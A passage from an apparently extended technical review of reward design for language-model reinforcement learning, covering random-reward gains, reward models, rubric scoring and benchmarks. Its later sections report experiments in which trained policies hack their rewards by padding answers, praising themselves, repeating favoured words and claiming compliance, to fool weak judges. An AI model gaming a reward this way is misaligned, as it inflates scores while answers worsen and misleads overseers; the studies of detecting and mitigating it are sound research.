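| Putting the answer in a box | 19.8 |
| Nothing: rewards handed out at random | 15.8 |

Llama and OLMo models did not show such gains. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison, random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, or harmed it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, gives later figures for the Qwen model: a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with true ones. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a test released after the model.

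Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because a rollout's advantage is then unrelated to its text and the upward and downward pushes cancel over many rollouts. The team attributed the gains to clipping, which limits changes to likely and unlikely tokens differently and so can favour habits the model already has. One useful habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing short programs as part of its reasoning and working out what they would print without running them. During training with useless rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

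Others think Qwen had seen the test problems in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the usual way of prompting Qwen made its starting score too low, which exaggerates any later gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this. Its training problems did not overlap with Qwen's listed training data, and it argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

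Contamination cannot be the full explanation, because similar gains appear on freshly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both random rewards and rewards for correct answers on OLMo 2, whose developers publish versions saved throughout training. Early versions barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later versions improved with those rewards but hardly improved with random ones. After mid-training began, random rewards could also produce large gains.

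In their most careful test, two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after mid-training began, trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier version, the later one went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run. Over 16 runs, however, its average gain was only 4.5 points, against 0.6 for the earlier version. This wide spread is roughly what we would expect if random updates change a model in many different ways and occasionally bring out a skill it already has. Reporting only the best run would greatly overstate the effect.

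In the original experiment, correct rewards still did better than random ones, most clearly on new problems and other model families, so the result does not show that rewards are irrelevant. It does show that even a 20-point rise in a benchmark score is not enough to conclude that a model has learned from its reward. An experimenter also needs a comparison run with random rewards, models from more than one family, problems newer than the model and a fair measurement of the starting score.

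The same caution applies to the sceptics' evidence. Yue and colleagues relied mainly on Qwen2.5 for mathematics, and Fan's breakdown comes from a Qwen2.5 model. If those models had already seen many of the test problems, their base versions may have had unusually wide coverage, which would have left less than usual for reinforcement learning to add.

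## How rewards for open-ended answers are built and tested

Almost all the experiments so far used tasks with answers that a program can check. People also ask language models questions like this one: "I'm 34 and have had a headache on most days for two weeks. Ibuprofen helps. Should I see a doctor?" One good answer lists the warning signs that call for urgent care and suggests an appointment if the headaches continue. Another asks about fever, eyesight and recent injuries before advising anything. A third focuses on the ibuprofen, because taking painkillers on most days can cause headaches. A program has no answer key to compare these answers with, and one that searched for the word "doctor" would also accept "you don't need a doctor".

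Experts cannot supply an agreed answer key either. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, comes with criteria that doctors wrote for judging the answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 doctors' judgements of whether an answer met one of these criteria. Doctors judging the same answer against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two doctors marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so their agreement was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

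A few unusually strict or lenient doctors do not explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about whether the model should ask for more information, which is the main difficulty with the headache question. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it was clear, but they were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

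Any list of what a good answer should contain will also leave something out. If the list doesn't cover pregnancy, an answer that recommends more ibuprofen to a user in late pregnancy loses no marks for it. RL still needs a numerical reward for every rollout, and developers have several ways of producing one.

### Scores learned from comparisons

In the classic method, the policy writes two or more answers to each prompt, a rater picks the better one, and developers repeat this for tens of thousands of prompts. They then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a single score r for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns two scores into a predicted preference:

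P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict a 50% preference. A gap of one point predicts 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a rater preferred the headache answer with the warning signs. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The size of the correction to the gap between the scores is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected, so the correction is nearly three times as large in the second case (73% against 27%).

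Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every answer's score for one prompt changes nothing. A score of 4 for a headache answer therefore means little by itself, and even less when compared with a score of 4 for a poem. This is not a problem for GRPO, which compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt. Giving each answer a single score is a more serious limitation. If half the raters always prefer brevity and the other half always prefer thoroughness, the model learns a compromise that matches neither group's preferences.

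Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. InstructGPT was OpenAI's direct predecessor to ChatGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues reported in the 2022 paper on it that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a second group of raters, the figure was 77%. The reward model predicted the first group's choices about 72% of the time. That looks poor, but with 73% agreement, even a model that always knew the majority's view would match an individual rater only 73% to 84% of the time. (The lower figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the higher one if every pair divides them equally.)

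Reward models also learn to reward features that merely accompany quality. A longer answer to the headache question tends to include more of the warning signs, so raters will often prefer it, and a model trained on their choices can learn to favour length itself. It can learn to favour headings and bullet points in the same way. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a policy with an existing reward model, Rubric-ARM, and tested the policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers. The policy's score rose by 9.1 points, but by only 2.5 on a version of the score that adjusts for style. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from presentation, which the benchmark's judge had also rewarded.

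### Judges that reason, compare or consult a reference

A Bradley–Terry model outputs a score without an explanation. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. For example, it might note that the answer diagnosed a tension headache without asking about fever. It takes more compute to run because it generates this text for every rollout, but developers can read its reasons, and it can use tools.

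Liu and Wang built ReVeR, a generative reward model with 4 billion parameters that can run Python programs while it judges answers. One test prompt required the letter p at least 15 times, and the two answers contained it 16 and 13 times. ReVeR counted with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which only reads the answers, applied the same criterion and chose wrongly every time. Across 11 test sets of answer pairs, ReVeR picked the preferred answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the best model with 32 billion parameters. Its lead came mostly from tests of following instructions, and the larger models did better on several others. Tools would help check a word limit on answers to the headache question, but they cannot determine whether the advice is too alarming.

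#### Comparing rollouts with each other

GRPO depends on how the rollouts in a group compare, and scoring them one at a time is an unreliable way to compare them. Suppose a judge scores eight decent answers to a question about headaches on a ten-point scale, giving seven of them an 8 and one a 7. GRPO then penalises the 7 as heavily as the only wrong answer in a group of eight mathematics solutions. If all eight got the same score, the policy would learn nothing from them.

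The alternative is to have the judge compare rollouts directly. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight rollouts under each of three to five criteria and recorded how often each rollout won. It gave more weight to criteria that clearly separated the rollouts and less to those that duplicated others. With this reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and advice, compared with 56.1 for the best method that scored answers one at a time. Replacing only the comparisons with separate scores lowered the average to 57.9, so the comparisons account for most of the gain.

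Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 comparisons, or 112 verdicts per prompt with four criteria. *RankBuffer* (2026) reduces this number by keeping a few earlier answers to each prompt, sorted from worst to best. The judge places each new rollout on that scale and directly compares only those that land in the same gap. The method beat the best separate-scoring method by 3.8 points on average and nearly matched the best ranking method with less than half the judging text. However, it spaces its rewards evenly from worst to best, so even if all eight answers are equally good, it rewards one and penalises another, which adds noise to the update.

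Both papers used the same language model to judge answers in training and in the final tests, so a policy that had only learned this judge's preferences would also have scored well. The gains were largest on AlpacaEval 2, which also compares answers in pairs, and much smaller on WildBench and WritingBench.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* provides better evidence, because people judged the result. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the original model to compare its stories. Even a model that cannot write a good story on demand may recognise the better of two. The team first had the model pick from several of its own attempts, and GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than the model's single attempts. During training, they added one criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. Human readers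 preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The experiment introduced comparisons and changing criteria together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

#### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge can also compare an answer with a good reference answer, much as a verifier uses the solution to a mathematics problem. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with 11 open models as judges on five collections of answer pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. With a reference and detailed instructions on using it, the judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time, against 73.7% with the team's own prompt without a reference. Simply adding a reference to two older prompts improved agreement by only about two points. References also raised the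 judges' agreement with each other from 76.6% to 81.4%.

The team then trained two small models, each acting as its own judge. Models whose judge had a reference scored an average of 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 higher on Arena-Hard than models whose judge had none. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the experiment did not test how reliable such a judge is in online RL.

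For the headache question, a reference helps most with facts, such as which symptoms are dangerous. It helps less when several quite different answers are good. The team told judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference, so if the reference left out painkiller overuse, an answer could lose credit for mentioning it.

### How rubrics turn criteria into a reward

A rubric replaces the overall verdict with smaller questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics that grade a few broad dimensions, such as clarity, from those that break quality down into yes-or-no statements. HealthBench uses yes-or-no statements, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The usual score is

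score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A very short rubric for the headache question might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +5 |
| Warns that frequent painkiller use can cause headaches | +3 |
| States a diagnosis without asking for more information | −4 |

An answer that lists the warning signs but declares the problem a tension headache meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 0.125. Adding the painkiller warning would raise the score to 0.5, even though the answer would still contain the premature diagnosis. ReVeR avoids such trade-offs for mandatory requirements by counting how many of them an answer meets. It uses the graded qualities only to separate answers that meet the same number.

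Small differences in the formula can matter. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves individual scores negative and limits only the average over all conversations. This makes a modest difference for a benchmark. But if the first version were used as a training reward, an answer that only makes a premature diagnosis would score the same as an empty one, so training would not favor the empty answer.

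Other differences have no effect under GRPO. Some rubrics turn a penalty into a positive criterion, here "+4: does not state a diagnosis without asking", and divide by the sum of all the weights. The example answer then scores 5/12, or 0.42, and an empty answer scores 0.33. But the new score is just the old one rescaled and shifted by constants. GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical.

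#### Who writes the criteria

Experts wrote HealthBench's roughly 48,000 criteria. Paying experts is affordable for a benchmark, but training may need rubrics for far more questions, so developers often have a language model write them, sometimes working from an expert's answer.

Model-written rubrics overlap little with those of experts. Liu and Wang compared rubrics from several rubric writers with those in RubricBench, a collection of prompts for which experts wrote criteria from the instruction alone. On chat prompts, the best rubric writer, ReVeR, included 31% of the experts' criteria, and about 38% of its own criteria matched one of theirs. On prompts with specific instructions, both figures were just under half. Two experts would probably write different lists too, so a mismatch is not always a mistake.

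The team then trained ReVeR's rubric writer further with RL, rewarding it when its criteria led the judge to choose the answer people had preferred. Average accuracy on answer pairs rose by one point, but the share of expert criteria it included fell from 31% to 27% on chat and from 47% to 39% on instructions. The rubric writer dropped some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, in favour of general qualities such as accuracy. A requirement that both answers meet doesn't help the judge choose between them, but a policy in training could still learn to violate it if the rubric leaves it out.

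### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known experiment with rubrics in RL is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI. The team collected about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer from an existing dataset. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o used the question and reference answer to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

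They used the rubrics in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checked every criterion separately, and a program added up fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. The team tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

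| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| None (Alibaba's instruction-tuned version) | 23.6% | 36.0% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Judge's mark, with reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Same general criteria for every question | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Explicit, o3-mini's rubrics | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | 29.8% | 30.3% |
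| Implicit, o3-mini's rubrics | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The headline 28% gain on HealthBench is a rise of seven percentage points, from 24.9% with a judge given neither a rubric nor a reference answer to 31.9% with rubrics. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric reached 31.6%, which is almost the same. The rubric writers had also seen the reference answers, so much of the benefit may come from the references rather than the rubrics.

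Another set of runs, trained on HealthBench's own questions, helps separate the effect of rubrics from that of reference answers. Policies trained with o3-mini's rubrics scored 35.9% when o3-mini had seen reference answers and 32.4% when it had not. Policies trained with a plain score from the judge reached 23.9%, in runs that seem comparable. If they are, rubrics are clearly better than a plain score when no reference is available, and a reference improves the rubrics further. When a good reference exists, adding a rubric is useful more for showing what is being rewarded than for raising the score.

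In one comparison with implicit scoring, removing the weights or the pitfalls from rubrics made little difference. Complete rubrics led to a score of 37.2%, rubrics without weights to 37.6%, and rubrics without pitfalls to 38.4%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by a point or two. Using the same general criteria for every question lowered it much more, to 29.0%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls models write rarely matter because models are bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make.

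Their published examples show other weaknesses. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, and the rubric makes this amount an essential criterion, so a cautious answer with a different dose would fail it. A chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word, so the policy earns points for explaining what immulcifiers do.

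The science results are weak. The best rubric method beat the plain mark by 4.5 points on GPQA, but its scores varied by about 4 points (one standard deviation) across four repeated tests, and one of the explicit versions ended no better than the base model. The earlier version of the paper reported relative gains of up to 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA, while the version published at ICLR in 2026 reports up to 31% and 7%. HealthBench also resembles the training, since in both a language model grades answers against a list of criteria. About half the medical training questions concern diagnosis and often have a definite answer, which makes them easier cases than advice on the headache.

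Rubrics may also let developers use smaller, cheaper judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, rubrics raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the gain was only 0.1 points, though the benefit does not simply shrink as judges get larger. Gunjal and colleagues also had judges score 3,027 pairs, each containing a good HealthBench answer and a copy that o3 had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size spotted the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved the most.

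### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Training a policy with every candidate reward would be expensive, so researchers usually test reward models on collections of answers whose quality they already know. The test on deliberately worsened answers was a small example. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger, widely used one, with 1,865 prompts, most of them questions that people had asked a chatbot. In all but one part, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

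The prompts cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions such as avoiding the letter u, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the right answers. When Malik and colleagues ran the benchmark, the best model averaged 84% overall but scored 66% on precise instructions. Models generally scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

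Because preferences are subjective, the team built RewardBench 2 so that nearly all the bad answers contain a definite flaw. A high score therefore suggests that a reward model would detect a false claim about ibuprofen, but it is little evidence of whether the model would choose well between the answer that lists warning signs and the one that asks questions first.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. It reports that its scores track the quality of the answers produced using those models more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

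### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's performance well when the model only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had a fixed model write 16 answers to each prompt, then had each of 113 reward models select the one it scored highest. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of how well reward models handle subtle errors and differences of style, reports a similar relation for code and mathematics. Most of the tasks in both studies have answers that a program can check, so the relation may be weaker for advice.

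Training is harder to predict. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models led to worse policies, but those that scored between about 50 and 68 on the benchmark led to similar results. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered much more than the benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had learned from different prompts, even for some of the benchmark's top scorers. The team advises developers to train a reward model for their own policy, using the recipe of a good existing one.

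*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve the policy less. Accuracy on prompts from the training data predicted improvement much better. The paper measured improvement mainly by the score from another reward model, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Each supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse at general questions, science, code and following instructions.

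Liu and Wang trained the same policy with four reward models, using both DPO and GRPO. The last two columns are average scores on tests of instruction following and chat, where the policy started at 53.9:

| Reward model | Accuracy on answer pairs | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, before RL of its rubric writer | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
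| ReVeR, after RL of its rubric writer | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Accuracy appears to predict the results in the table quite well if Rubric-ARM is excluded. GRPO with Rubric-ARM left the policy worse than before training, partly because the policy learned to end its answers by claiming to have followed the instructions. The same reward model did no harm with DPO. Rubric-ARM was made for comparing pairs and is awkward to use for scoring single rollouts, which may explain some of the difference.

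The most likely reason for these failures is that a benchmark tests the reward model on a fixed set of answers, while RL keeps moving the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Picking the best of 16 headache answers only selects from what the original model would write. A reward-model error that affects one answer in a thousand barely changes a benchmark score, but RL can train the policy to exploit it in every answer.

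A test for this has to include some training and use a judge other than the one that supplied the reward. Motwani and colleagues ran such a test on a fixed rubric in the fiction experiments. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the policy's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-5.2, did not consistently improve.

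## Experiments that train against a flawed reward

Motwani and colleagues tested a fixed rubric using the standard design for studying reward hacking. The experimenter trains a policy on one score, the training score, and at intervals has a stronger judge grade the policy's answers. The judge's grades make up the reference score, which never influences training. If both scores rise, the policy is probably getting better. If the training score keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting flaws in the training score.

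### The over-optimisation curve

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements the team needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The team used these labels to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against the smaller models. The large model supplied the reference score.

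They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in reference score followed these curves:

RL: R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β d)

α sets how much each unit of distance gains early on, and β sets how fast the gains shrink and turn into losses. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and it is back to zero when d reaches 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak out to 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, while α in the RL curve hardly changed.

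Gao and colleagues explain the two terms by different kinds of error. Suppose the training score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting answers that score one point higher then raises true quality by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

on average. If the noise varies as much as the quality, the gain is half a point. This kind of error wastes effort, but true quality never falls as the training score rises. A downturn needs something else, either noise with a less well-behaved distribution or errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. A reward model's preference for length is a typical case.

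In these experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings. Policy size also made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

Later papers extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They proved, for a simplified model, that the gain can be at most about

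σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the policy further gains nothing, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. If every answer is relevant, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only about a tenth. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but in those experiments the team selected or reweighted a model's answers rather than updating a policy by RL.

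Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found the same rise and fall with RL on a much newer policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, separately, on short stories. The reward model's score kept rising in both, while the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

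To counter the hacking, the team had another language model read a sample of rollouts every five steps and write penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The final score was then 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for stories, both above the best scores without penalties. Retraining the reward model on these habits did not stop the hacking.

### Rubrics graded by a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether a rubric is harder to exploit than a learned score because it spells out what it rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers to produce a reference score, so any gap between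 the training and reference scores had to come from the judge used in training.

The team compared five candidate judges with the panel. The worst, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with it on only 62% of medical criteria. For training they chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

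| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
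| HealthBench score after medical training | peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

A rising share of false credits does not by itself prove that the policy was exploiting the judge, because chance errors make up more of the new credits as real improvement slows. But with the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off, and a quarter of the gain on HealthBench had disappeared by step 450. In the medical runs with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

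Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. For example, a criterion for the headache question might require both a list of warning signs and advice to seek urgent care if one appears, and the judge might credit an answer that gave only the list. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge gave only about a seventh as many false credits, split among the three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

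The team also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising at or near the end.

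### A rubric that omits what matters

A better judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those of the original model, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

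In this case the judge mostly applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric itself was flawed. About 90% of its weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and less than 9% to criteria for what it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts a good answer mentions is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. HealthBench has a similar bias, with 76% of its weight on content that should be present, so a rising HealthBench score is weak evidence that the rubric's omissions did no damage.

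If a judge is being fooled, a developer can replace it with a more accurate one. That won't fix an incomplete rubric, because the new judge will apply the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more prohibitions would have helped.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

Nobody knows in advance which of an ordinary judge's errors a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the experimenter chooses the error. One judge scores an answer against the rubric. A second checks for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present. The first judge's score serves as the reference.

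The team trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases: towards certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. They tried each bias on HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Six of the eight runs ended in hacking. In the other two, the policy never took up blessings on VerInstruct or the special format on HealthBench, probably because it hardly ever produced them on those tasks. The argument about missing signal from the dispute over new abilities applies here too, since a policy cannot learn to exploit an error it never encounters.

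Hacking began sooner when the feature was associated with good answers early in training. On VerInstruct, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to do the task well, and hacking began at about step 116. Self-praise was associated with worse answers, and the policy didn't begin to exploit it until about step 478. The pattern held across all six runs, though that is a small sample. Once hacking had begun, it spread quickly except in the format run, where the feature was harder for the policy to produce. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

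The harm depended on the planted bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The score still rose to 44.4 with a bias towards certain words, but fell to 36.1 with a bias towards self-praise. A policy can therefore hack its reward and still end up somewhat better than it started, so a single test at the end may miss the hacking.

### Dropping criteria at random

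If a policy exploits a rubric because the same criteria earn points at every step, changing the criteria should make this harder. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All rollouts for a prompt lost the same criteria, because GRPO would otherwise compare answers graded on different rubrics. On average, this leaves the direction of the update roughly unchanged but adds noise, mostly to the advantages of answers whose score comes from a single criterion.

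GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, gave the reference scores. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions:

| Reference score | Best, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | Steps 400–600, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

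Dropout reduced the damage, by as much as 7 points on ResearchQA, but did not prevent it. The ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who could afford occasional checks with the stronger judge would have done better to stop training near step 200, when the score was about 67. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no such judge or wants to keep training for other reasons.

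Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the reference score further.

### Making criteria count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench for coverage, the score on each question's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, the score on broader criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. The paper attributes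 this to the weighted sum, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters make up the points with easy extras.

Small edits to the model's answers revealed the problem before any training. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, if the policy meets each of the first three half the time, meeting the fourth is worth 4 × 0.5³, or half its value in a plain sum. If the policy meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth is worth 2.9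 times its value in a plain sum. The policy therefore gains more by completing a group than by meeting scattered criteria.

With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8 and coverage 35.0. Both were higher than with the ordinary rubric, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge score the whole list at once, a much simpler change, gave about the same gain and recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness. Plain fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection, with no RL, scored higher than the untrained model, so the best remedy for this task and model size may have been not to use RL.

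The tests support the paper's diagnosis, at least in medicine. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss, while cutting the answers' length by 42% made almost no difference. Raising the KL penalty restored appropriateness only at levels that stopped the policy from learning.

### When a cheap judge was good enough

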